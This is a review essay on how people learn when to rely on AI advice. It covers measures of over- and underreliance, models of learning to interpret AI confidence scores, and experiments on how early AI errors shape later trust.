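# How people learn when to rely on AI, and how early experience shapes later reliance

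## Reliance strategies, assistance policies and what there is to learn

In research on AI-assisted decision making, people receive a recommendation from an AI system and then make the final decision themselves. Many experiments give each person a long run of similar decisions. In one online task, built by a group at Harvard, participants play doctor to one sick alien after another for twenty minutes. Each alien has a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, and the participant prescribes one of five medicines. For each alien, a red box on the screen recommends a medicine and gives a one-line reason. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, set the AI to recommend the best medicine about 60% of the time, a medicine that works but is not the best 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the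 time.

After seeing a few aliens, the participant needs a reliance strategy, which is a settled way of using advice across a series of tasks. She can check the medicine recommended in the red box by tracing it back through the rules, accept it unchecked, or ignore it and solve the puzzle herself. When Swaroop and colleagues asked participants in their pilot studies how they had used the AI, many said that they had either ignored it or relied on it heavily. *PA-User* (2026) describes a simulated reader with much the same options, who accepts, verifies or discards each item of AI-generated content depending on trust, the stakes and how much effort the reader can still make.

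Reliance means acting on the AI's advice, which an observer can see. Trust is a person's belief, or stated confidence, that the AI will help. The two often rise and fall together, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Fields use the terms differently, which causes some confusion. For example, *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experimental economics, uses "trust" for the behaviour itself.

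Overreliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong or not the best available, and underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. A participant who accepts all advice never underrelies but follows all of the AI's errors, while one who ignores all advice avoids most of those errors but rejects good advice on the questions she gets wrong alone.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. But agreement does not show reliance, because the two answers can match even when the person ignores the AI. For example, suppose an AI answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person who never looks at its advice answers 75% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 52.5% of the questions and both are wrong on 7.5%, so they agree 60% of the time.

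The experimenter needs the answer the person would have given alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, explicitly assumes that the experimenter has the person's own prediction from before the advice. Having it also allows a comparison with the best result anyone could reach by combining that prediction with the AI's. Experimenters usually collect it through a three-stage procedure known as the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile, then saw the AI's prediction, then gave a final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis collected a first answer in a similar way.

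Once the experimenter has recorded a person's first answers, she can measure how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the two differ. This measure excludes questions on which they already agreed. In those cases, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) note in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgement.

The switch rate doesn't measure whether people switch when they should. If the AI is right in half of the disagreements, a person who switches in half of them may have accepted every correct recommendation or every wrong one. So researchers split the disagreements by whether the AI was right. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and the person either switches or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

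| First answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Underreliance |

Published over-reliance rates are not always comparable, because studies divide by different totals. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the disagreements in which the AI was wrong, and defines over-reliance as the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the same switches by all disagreements. Suppose a person disagrees with the AI 20 times, the AI is wrong in 5 of those cases, and she switches in all 5. Her over-reliance is 100% on the first definition and 25% on the second.

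When people see the AI's advice from the start, there is no first answer to compare with their final one. Asking for a first answer is the best way to measure reliance, but it may also change how much people rely on the advice. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), summarising earlier experiments, suggests that making people think before they see the recommendation can reduce overreliance, though it may also increase underreliance.

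The Harvard studies avoid this problem with a measure that needs no first answer. They take the questions on which the AI's recommendation was wrong or suboptimal and calculate the share on which the participant gave the same answer as the AI. In the group's second study, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the measure ignores the chance that a participant would have given the same bad answer anyway. They expect this to raise everyone's rate by roughly the same amount, and only slightly, because each question has many possible answers. That seems right for a wrong medicine picked at random, but it is less convincing for a suboptimal medicine, which does treat the alien and which a hurried participant could easily find without help. Weaker puzzle-solvers probably also make the same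 mistakes as the AI more often on their own. The measure is probably good enough for sorting participants into higher and lower overreliance, but the absolute figures are likely somewhat too high.

A low overreliance rate can come from either checking the AI's recommendations or ignoring them, so the rate alone isn't enough to identify the strategy. Swaroop and colleagues included cases where the AI recommends a medicine that works but isn't the best one, partly to help tell these strategies apart. A participant who only checks that the recommended medicine works will accept it, while one who ignores the recommendation and solves the puzzle may find the better medicine.

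An average over a whole session can also hide a change of strategy. Someone who accepts everything for ten minutes and checks everything for the next ten may have the same average as someone who checks every other question throughout. Raees and Papangelis found that most of the experiments they reviewed measured reliance interaction by interaction and revealed little about how it develops. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used a simulated AI, so even the better measures mostly describe newcomers to an unfamiliar task.

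### Assistance policies

An assistance policy is the rule that decides, for each question, whether the person sees the AI's advice, when, and in what form. Under AI-before, which is very common, the person sees the recommendation before making any decision. Under AI-after, the person gives a first answer, then sees the recommendation and may change it. A policy can also withhold advice, and experimenters use this No-AI condition as a comparison. In the time-pressure study, Swaroop and colleagues added a mixed condition in which each question got AI-before, AI-after or no advice at random.

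Other policies vary the assistance with the circumstances. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes systems that give a recommendation only when they estimate that it will help, and interfaces that give one only when the user asks. *When not to help* (2025) models a simpler case in which the AI gives or withholds advice at each step, and the person follows or ignores the advice. The advice in that model is always correct, so ignoring it is the only possible mistake. If the advice can be wrong, following it can also be a mistake, and the person has a reason to check it.

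### When checking pays

Accepting AI advice without checking it can be a reasonable choice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of engaging with the task against the benefits, and tested this by varying both. Overreliance fell when they paid a larger bonus for correct work, and rose when they made the AI's explanations harder to understand and so more effort to engage with. They conclude that overreliance is "at least, in part, a strategic choice".

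A simple rule gives a benchmark for that choice. Checking is worth it when

*chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking catches the error × cost of the error > cost of checking.*

Suppose an uncaught error wastes 10 minutes, and a check takes 1 minute and catches 90% of errors. If the AI is wrong on 20% of questions, a check saves 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes. If the AI is wrong on 5% of questions, the same check saves only 0.45 minutes and is not worth doing. The break-even error rate is about 11%. Below that rate, a person who accepts every answer will sometimes overrely, by definition, but will still save time on average compared with checking every answer.

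Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a fuller version of the rule from a model of a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and verify the result. These options correspond to ignoring, accepting and checking. In their notation, the net gain from verifying with effort *s* is

(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) × *p*_w − *C*_w] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*_v(*s*).

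Here 1 − *p*ₐ is the AI's error rate, *φ*(*s*) is the chance of detecting an error, and *C*_v(*s*) is the cost of verifying. The term in square brackets is the value of catching an error. Catching an error only helps if the worker then redoes the task correctly, at a cost of *C*_w. She succeeds with probability *p*_w, and if she does, she gains the benefit *b* and avoids the loss *ℓ*. The 10 minutes in the example must therefore already account for the time and risk of correcting the error.

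In the model, for a given level of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work she delegates, so her best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. A small difference in skill at spotting errors can therefore lead two similar workers to work in quite different ways, even if neither is biased. This is one possible reason why people might describe themselves as either ignoring the AI or relying on it, though a theorem about rational workers is not evidence of how real workers behave. Huang and colleagues also show that the worker's best choice may be bad for her employer, who bears a different share of the loss when an error gets through.

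By the same reasoning, ignoring the adviser makes sense when checking an answer takes about as long as working it out from scratch, or when the advice is so often wrong that little of it passes a check.

### What the user has to learn, and from what

The rule assumes that the person knows the numbers. A new user does not, and the most obvious one she has to learn is how often the AI is wrong. A short run of questions gives her only a rough estimate. An adviser that errs 20% of the time still has about an 11% chance of getting ten answers in a row right, while one that errs 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of making at least one error in the first ten. Her early estimate can therefore easily fall on the wrong side of the break-even point.

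It also helps to know which questions the AI gets wrong. Suppose half the questions are easy for the AI and half are hard, and it errs on 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. The average is again 20%. A user who knows only the average will check everything and gain a net 80 minutes over 100 questions. A user who can tell easy questions from hard ones will check only the hard ones and gain 107.5 minutes. She also has to learn how long checking takes her and how many errors she misses, and both may improve with practice.

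One way she can learn all this is through outcome feedback, where she is told after a decision whether she, the AI or both were right. Feedback on the AI's answers reveals its errors whatever strategy she follows. Outside experiments, feedback often comes late or never. Both Harvard studies gave it only during the practice questions, not during the main task.

Without feedback, a user has to rely on her own checks, so what she learns depends on the strategy she already has. A person who accepts every recommendation unchecked has few chances to find out that some were wrong, and so has little reason to start checking. A person who never looks at the advice cannot discover that it has been good. Someone who checks gathers evidence, but that evidence is only as good as her checks. In the alien task, a participant who checks only that each recommended medicine works would judge the adviser's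 advice sound about 80% of the time, although it recommends the best medicine only about 60% of the time.

The assistance policy affects how much of this evidence the user gets. Under AI-after, she already has her own answer when the recommendation arrives, so any disagreement suggests that she or the AI has made a mistake. Under AI-before, she can make that comparison only if she chooses to solve the problem herself. The form of assistance people see first may therefore affect the strategy they learn.

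## Learning from feedback how far to believe an AI's stated confidence

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. If a user cannot tell which questions are hard for the AI, the score could show her which answers need checking, but only if she knows how to read it. An AI is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence are right, and so on. It is overconfident if it is right less often than its scores suggest, and underconfident if it is right more often. With enough feedback, a user might learn to correct for either.

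Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 online participants. On each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of moving coloured dots. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as having the most dots, along with its confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately saw whether their judgement was right. Each right judgement earned one cent, and the session took about nine minutes.

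The dots were there only to make the task look realistic. Every animation had equal numbers of each colour, so watching closely didn't help. The AI was right half the time, so a participant who always answered "correct" would score about 50%. To do better, participants had to learn what the AI's confidence scores meant. Li and Steyvers randomly gave each participant one of four AIs, which differed only in how their confidence scores related to whether their answers were correct.

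| AI | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

When stated confidence was 50%, the standard AI was therefore right about half the time, the overconfident AI was almost always wrong, and the underconfident AI was almost always right.

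Participants improved a lot in all four conditions. With the overconfident AI, they judged 62% of its wrong answers to be correct in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. With the reversed AI, they started out below chance, presumably because they assumed that high confidence meant an answer was likely to be correct.

It's a little surprising that people had so much to learn about the standard AI. Someone who believed every answer with a score above 50% would have been right about 97% of the time from the start, while participants were right 62% of the time. Perhaps they went by what they thought they had seen in the dots, or doubted that the score meant anything. Part of the improvement in every condition was probably just learning that the score was worth using.

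The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones much more cleanly than a real system's scores usually do. Based on Li and Steyvers's distributions, even the standard AI was right about 96% of the time when its score was 60%. Participants therefore only had to find the cut-off above which to believe the AI (or below which, for the reversed AI), rather than learn fine distinctions between 60% and 80%. People would probably learn more slowly from an AI that was right 60% of the time when its score was 60%, because the feedback would be noisier.

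### The learning rule

Li and Steyvers model this learning in two steps. The first describes how a person interprets a confidence score, and the second describes how that interpretation changes after feedback.

The reading step uses log-odds, which for a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has about 1.39, and 20% has about −1.39. If *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

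log-odds(*v*) = *b* + *w* × log-odds(*c*).

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is her sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence. When the stated confidence is 50%, its log-odds is zero, so *v* depends on *b* alone. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value. Someone with *w* = 0 ignores the scores, and if *w* is negative, she trusts the AI less when its score is higher.

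Li and Steyvers estimate that participants started, on average, with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. A person with these values reads a confidence score of 80% as about 83%, but reads 50% as about 65% and 20% as about 41%. So participants at first trusted the AI too much mainly when its score was low.

After each trial, the person compares what she expected with what happened. Let *g* be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is *g* − *v*, and both numbers move in proportion to it:

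new *b* = *b* + *α* × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *α* × (*g* − *v*) × log-odds(*c*)

The learning rate, *α*, sets how much she adjusts after each trial. This way of updating is a form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on Pavlovian conditioning.

For example, suppose a person with the average starting values sees an answer with 80% confidence.

1. Her estimate has log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56, so *v* is about 0.83.
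2. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.83 = −0.83.
3. With a learning rate of 0.18 for both numbers, *b* falls by 0.18 × 0.83 = 0.15, to about 0.45.
4. *w* falls by 0.18 × 0.83 × 1.39 = 0.21, to about 0.48.
5. The next time she sees 80%, her estimate has log-odds of 0.45 + 0.48 × 1.39 = 1.12, and she reads the score as about 0.75.

The rate of 0.18 is only an illustration. It is the centre of the range that Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting the model, and many of the fitted rates were far from it.

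This one error also changes how she reads other scores. She now reads 50% as about 61% instead of 65%, and 20% as about 45% instead of 41%. Her reading of 20% goes up because a confident error suggests that all the scores, including low ones, are less informative than she thought. After enough confident errors, *w* drops below zero, and she takes a higher score to mean that the AI is less likely to be right. An error at 50% confidence lowers *b* but doesn't change *w*.

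Over the 50 trials, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Both changes were the right correction. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 with these two AIs and the standard one, but fell from 0.59 to −1.2 with the reversed AI.

A perfect reader of these scores would have had a sensitivity (*w*) of about 8 (or −8 for the reversed AI), and participants ended well short of that. Their low figures could reflect inconsistent answers rather than a misunderstanding of the scores. In the model, someone who thinks the AI is 83% likely to be right answers "correct" 83% of the time, although it would be best to answer "correct" every time. A participant who understands the scores but answers inconsistently will therefore look less sensitive to them. *w* reflects both understanding and consistency, and the experiment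 can't separate the two.

The full model gives each person four learning rates, one each for *b* and *w* when the AI is right and one each when it is wrong. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after errors (a rate of 0.46) than after right answers (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed faster after right answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the most informative feedback. For example, people react strongly to a confident mistake because it reveals that the AI is overconfident.

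That conclusion seems too strong. The model keeps each person's learning rates fixed for the whole session, so a participant whose AI is overconfident has rates suited to that from the first trial, before she can know it is overconfident. The fitted rates seem more likely to summarise how people's responses changed during the session than to describe a way of learning they brought to it.

The model does decently for such a simple rule, matching participants' judgements on 75% of trials, where guessing would match 50%. However, Li and Steyvers do not report how well it predicts the judgements of people whose data were not used to fit it, or whether a rival model would do better.

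### Who failed to learn the reversed signal

The average of 69% for the reversed AI combines participants who learned with many who did not. Li and Steyvers counted a participant as a learner if she got more than 60% of the last 20 trials right. In the reversed condition, 44% of participants did not meet this criterion, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. If the non-learners were guessing by the end, the learners must have averaged about 84%, nearly as high as people with the other AIs.

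The 60% cut-off is rough. A participant who guesses has about a 13% chance of passing, and one whose true accuracy is 70% has about a 23% chance of failing. Inattention also causes some failures. If up to 15% of people fail even with an ordinary AI, perhaps a third of the failures here had nothing to do with the reversal. Still, chance and inattention don't explain most of the gap.

Both groups started, on average, believing that higher confidence means higher accuracy. By trial 50, the average *w* was −2.15 for learners and 0.01 for non-learners. Learners had a much higher fitted learning rate for *w* after the AI made an error (0.50, compared with 0.015 for non-learners). Their rate was also higher after a right answer (0.14, compared with 0.04). The learning rates for baseline trust were similar in the two groups.

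With the starting values from the worked example and *b* held fixed, two errors at 80% confidence would push *w* below zero at the learners' rate. At the non-learners' rate, it would take about 45 such errors, and the AI made only about 25 errors in the entire session. A starting belief can therefore persist despite a lot of contrary evidence if each piece moves it only slightly, and a few more minutes of the same feedback would not have changed much.

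Li and Steyvers describe the non-learners as resistant to changing their initial reading of the scores. But an average *w* of 0.01 means that, by the end, they were no longer treating high confidence as a good sign. As a group they had more or less dropped the starting belief, and what they had failed to do was replace it with the opposite one. That might be because someone who decides that the scores are noise has no reason to look for a pattern in them. (The average could also hide a mixture of people who still believed the scores and people who had half-learned the reversal.)

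The learning rates don't explain why some people learned and others didn't. Li and Steyvers estimated the rates from the same judgements they used to sort people into the two groups, so someone who never changed her answers would get a low rate whatever the reason, whether boredom or a stubborn belief about confidence.

### An earlier model, with hidden levels of trust

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, instead used a hidden Markov model, which describes something that moves between a few states nobody can observe directly. The next state depends on the current one, and each state makes certain visible behaviour more or less likely. Here the hidden states are levels of trust in the AI, and the visible behaviour is accepting or rejecting its recommendation.

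They fitted the model to data from 245 crowd workers, who each saw 20 profiles of people and decided whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI recommended an answer each time and was right on 15 of the 20. Workers gained 10 points for a right decision. For a wrong one, about half of them lost 5 points and the rest lost 20. They all found out immediately after each decision whether it was right.

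The model has three parts:

- The initial trust model gives the chance that a person starts in each state, based on her background and the first task.
- The trust dynamics model gives the chance of moving from one state to another. This depends on the current task, the stakes, and what happened last time: whether the AI was right, and whether the person had accepted its advice.
- The decision model gives the chance that she accepts the next recommendation. It depends on her state, and also directly on the task and the last feedback.

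This example uses made-up numbers to show one step, ignoring the direct effects. Suppose people accept 90% of recommendations in the high-trust state, 70% in the medium state and 40% in the low state. After accepting a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, a high-trust user has a 70% chance of staying in the high state, 20% of dropping to medium and 10% of dropping to low. Her chance of accepting the next recommendation is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.81, down from 0.90.

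Li, Lu and Yin found that three states fitted the data best, and labelled them low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted the AI's advice. In the fitted model, a high-trust participant who accepted a recommendation was about 15 percentage points more likely to stay in the high state if it proved right than if it proved wrong. In general, the AI's successes stopped trust from falling but did little to raise it, though trust rose slightly among people who had rejected the advice and then learned it was right. Higher stakes made all three states a little more stable.

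Some of the model's estimates look odd. For example, low-trust participants were an estimated 23 points *less* likely to move up to medium trust after accepting good advice than after accepting bad advice. It's hard to think of a psychological reason for this. People in the low-trust state accept advice less often, so perhaps there were too few cases to estimate this difference well.

The model was better than several rivals at predicting the decisions of people whose data had not been used to fit it. One rival was a cost-benefit model, in which people estimate the AI's accuracy from its recent record and then work out whether accepting or rejecting its advice would benefit them more. Li, Lu and Yin argue more broadly that an emotional process, trust, drives reliance, and that earlier models put too much weight on calculation.

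This comparison doesn't settle much about whether people weigh costs and benefits. The cost-benefit model used only the AI's record and the stakes, while the hidden Markov model also used the details of each profile and the person's background. A user who weighs costs and benefits sensibly would look at the profile too. The researchers never asked participants how much they trusted the AI, so the hidden states could just as well be beliefs about its accuracy. Participants also gave no first answer of their own, so "accepting" a recommendation here means only agreeing with it, which may not be reliance.

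The two models are good for different things. Suppose the AI makes an error at 90% confidence with one user and at 50% with another. With the starting values and learning rate from the worked example, the learning rule predicts that the first user's *w* falls from 0.69 to 0.34 and the second user's doesn't change. The hidden Markov model doesn't use confidence scores, so it treats the two errors as the same. But unlike the learning rule, it distinguishes between a user who accepted the wrong answer and one who rejected it, and it can take account of the stakes. It also predicts what people decide, whereas the learning rule predicts only whether they think the AI is right.

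Neither model includes whether people check the AI's answers. Someone who accepts an answer after working through it would produce the same data as someone who accepts it without checking it. So both models describe how willing people are to go along with an AI, which is only part of a reliance strategy.

### With an answer of one's own, and without feedback

Nobody could solve the dot task in Li and Steyvers's experiment, so participants had no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. In most real uses, people know something about the question, and that changes how they should act on the same confidence score. If a user thinks an AI's answer is 60% likely to be right, she should accept it when she is only 50% sure of her own answer and reject it when she is 90% sure of a different one. To rely on the AI well, she therefore has to judge her own accuracy as well as interpret the score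 correctly.

Under good conditions, people can learn to judge well how far to believe an AI's stated confidence. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into everyday categories such as cat, chair and truck. For three quarters of the photographs, the screen showed an AI's answer and confidence from the start. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial. Their accuracy came close to the theoretical maximum, which is the share of photographs that either the person alone or the AI gets right. Even people who were more accurate than their AI did better with it than without it.

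The researchers suggest three reasons: people are experts at recognising everyday objects, the task made them stop and rate their own confidence, and feedback taught them what the AI was good at. These all seem plausible, but every participant had all three advantages, so the experiment can't show how much the feedback contributed.

Trying a task before seeing an AI's advice does little to protect people from bad advice if they are bad at the task. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice and its confidence (high, medium or low), and could then change their answer. The AI was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the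 AI's confidence matched its correctness, but by only 2 points where it didn't.

Some of that difference comes from the design. The matching puzzles were the ones where right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, so anyone who took the labels at face value was bound to do well on them and badly on the others. The high and low labels matched the accuracy of the advice on 8 puzzles and contradicted it on 7, so there was no consistent relation to learn. The study does show that people mostly go along with stated confidence when they have little else to go on, even after committing to an answer of their own.

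The other big difference from ordinary use is that Li and Steyvers's participants found out on every trial whether the AI was right, whatever they had answered. Outside the laboratory, what a user finds out often depends on her own choices. Without feedback, she can still compare the advice with her own opinion. Pescetelli and Yeung, in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), found that people could learn which advisers were accurate and well calibrated without ever seeing the right answers. This works because an accurate adviser tends to agree with a reasonably accurate person, especially when that person is confident.

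But agreement is an imperfect substitute. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, participants chose between an adviser who was more often right and one who more often agreed with them. In the two experiments without feedback, they showed no overall preference. With feedback, in a task about dates, they picked the accurate adviser about 83% of the time. The groups were small (about 30 people each in the dates task), but the difference was very large. People who get no feedback may therefore be as happy with an AI that makes the same mistakes they do as with one that would correct them.

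Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether warning users that an AI's confidence scores are off could spare them the slow learning. They ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants guessed which of three American cities a photograph showed, saw the answer of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, after ten practice photographs without feedback, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. In the second, participants got feedback during practice and also read a statement about whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and about three quarters recognised it.

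The feedback didn't help participants much. On the next 30 photographs, which came without feedback, advice from the overconfident AI raised their accuracy by 8.0 percentage points, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment. Advice from the underconfident AI raised it by 7.0 points, compared with 6.5. Neither difference was statistically significant. People with the overconfident AI followed less of its bad advice but also rejected more of its good advice. People with the underconfident AI came to trust its predictions less than those in the first experiment did, even though the correct response to an underconfident AI is to trust it more.

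Li and Steyvers's participants made that correction successfully, and it isn't obvious why the results differ. Ten practice photographs are probably too few to reveal a 10-point gap, so most people must have recognised the problem mainly because the statement described it. "Unconfident" may also just sound like a criticism. If so, the warning lowered people's opinion of the AI in general without showing them how to adjust its scores, which participants in the dot task learned from fifty rounds of feedback.

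## Meeting the system's errors early: lasting distrust or better checking?

Feedback can teach people how much to trust an AI, but a new user may form an opinion before she has seen many of its answers. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get its first two answers wrong for about one user in 25. That user might distrust it for good, even if it then does as well for her as for everyone else. Or she might learn early to check its answers, and end up using it better than someone whose first ten answers were all correct. Experiments have found some evidence for both outcomes, but they measured different things.

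### The same answers in a different order

The cleanest way to study the effect of order is to show everyone the same answers and change only the sequence. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, did this with 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each shown with a species label and a highlighted area that supposedly explained the label. An entomologist on the research team played the part of the classifier, writing 19 correct labels and 21 wrong ones.

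Some participants saw all the correct labels first and then all the wrong ones, and the rest saw the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. They got no feedback, so they had to spot the errors themselves. Of the 111 people in the analysis, 55 had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and 56 knew little or nothing about it.

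Order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the system and overestimated its accuracy either way. It made a large difference to the people who knew about insects, and those who saw the errors first reported lower average trust than any other group. Only 8 of these 27 people said their trust rose during the session, while 11 said they had strongly distrusted the system and 5 said their trust had fallen, although the system was getting better. One participant noticed the improvement but had already found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous". Among the 28 experienced people who saw the correct labels first, 21 said their trust started high and then fell.

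The gap in average trust is weaker evidence of a lasting impression than it looks, because such a gap can appear even when order has no lasting effect. Someone whose trust at each rating equaled the share of labels that had been right so far would average about 80% over eight ratings if she saw the correct labels first, and about 17% if she saw the errors first. In both cases, her trust would end at 47.5%.

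Responses at the end of the session are more informative, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Experienced participants who had seen the correct labels first still gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy than those who had seen the errors first. The difference would have been reversed if they had mainly remembered the last few photographs, so this looks like a lasting first impression. However, the effect of order on a final trust questionnaire narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055) and was not significantly larger for experienced participants than for novices. The early labels had some lasting effect, but it was probably smaller than the average ratings suggest.

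Twenty-one errors in a row is also an extremely bad start, and it gives an entomologist good reason to think the system doesn't work. Participants only rated the system, so the experiment can't show whether they would have ignored its advice or checked it more carefully.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, studied a situation closer to ordinary use, where an AI that performs well makes an occasional error. Their 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving algorithmic advice. Stated trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people are more tolerant of errors once they have seen a system perform well.

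That explanation is plausible, though a significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in another don't prove that the two drops differ. The recovery is just as important, since the harm from an early error faded within the 14 cases.

*When Algorithms Err* reports two experiments in which reliance after a substantial error depended on when the error came and how people used the algorithm in making their decision. A summary of what seems to be the same research, in Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, reports that early mistakes reduce confidence more than later ones, even if the AI is accurate afterwards. People who could adjust how much they depended on the AI were also more satisfied and more willing to rely on it. Perhaps someone who can take part of the advice has less need to reject all of it.

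### Rejecting advice and rejecting it again

The experiments above compare groups of people, but Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) followed individual decisions round by round in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*. In the main part of their experiment, 88 people played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents, advised by an algorithm that looked for patterns in an opponent's moves. In each round, players picked a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their move or switched. Afterwards they could see the result and what the other choice would have brought.

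Always taking the algorithm's advice would have raised players' win rate from 30.8% to 35.2% and lowered their loss rate from 35.3% to 30.6%. But players rejected half of the recommendations that contradicted their own first choice, and they finished almost exactly level with opponents who had no help.

Gill and colleagues report that participants underused the algorithm particularly after early errors, but the correlations give this mixed support. The number of losing recommendations in the first five rounds barely predicted how often a player rejected advice later (a correlation of 0.14, not statistically significant). The correlation was 0.31 for the first 20 rounds, but 20 rounds out of 50 is no longer very early. Winning recommendations in the first five rounds were a better predictor (−0.29), so a good start seems to have mattered at least as much as a bad one.

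The researchers also didn't control when the errors came. A player whose opponent was hard to predict would tend to get bad advice both early and late, so players may have rejected some of the later advice because of later errors.

The evidence that rejecting advice leads to more rejection is stronger. When advice contradicted their first choice, players who had just rejected such advice rejected it again 72% of the time, compared with 26% for players who had just accepted it. Part of this gap exists because some people reject more advice than others. But Gill and colleagues also compared each player with herself. After a draw, the odds that she would reject the next piece of advice were still about 2.6 times as high if she had just rejected contradicting advice as if she had accepted it.

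Players also judged themselves less harshly than the algorithm. A draw after rejecting advice encouraged them to reject it again as much as a win did. After rejecting advice and losing, they were still more likely to reject later advice than after accepting advice and drawing, unless they could see that the algorithm's move would have won.

These patterns may not hold much beyond games against other people. When all 176 participants in the experiment played against a copy of the algorithm, they rejected 44% of the advice, compared with 35% when playing against people, and early losing recommendations no longer predicted later rejection.

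### Newer experiments, and some with no effect

Some newer results suggest the opposite. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, with an AI's classification of every image. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. In most conditions, the AI made one mistake, flagging something harmless. The mistake was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust in the AI once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

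Average trust was nearly the same whether the mistake came first (3.11) or last (3.01). A severe mistake at the end did hurt trust, which averaged 2.72 afterward, compared with 3.35 after a mild mistake at the end. The significant differences between individual conditions were all in the military role. Some participants in the social media role said that an error on the first image had given them a bad impression, which improved as the AI got everything else right.

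This result does not contradict Kahr and colleagues. A participant whose AI erred on the first image saw 13 correct classifications before rating it, while one whose AI erred on the last image rated it immediately, before the effect of the error could fade. Kahr and colleagues tracked the fall and the recovery, while Freel and colleagues took only one rating at the end. Early errors could therefore easily cause a bigger drop in Kahr and colleagues' experiment and still appear less harmful in Freel and colleagues'. There were also only about 23 people in each of the 16 conditions.

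A 2025 conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance similarly reports that trust was higher after an early error than after a late one. But the timing made no significant difference to how strongly participants followed the AI's recommendations. The abstract suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors, in which case we can conclude little from the lack of an effect on behaviour.

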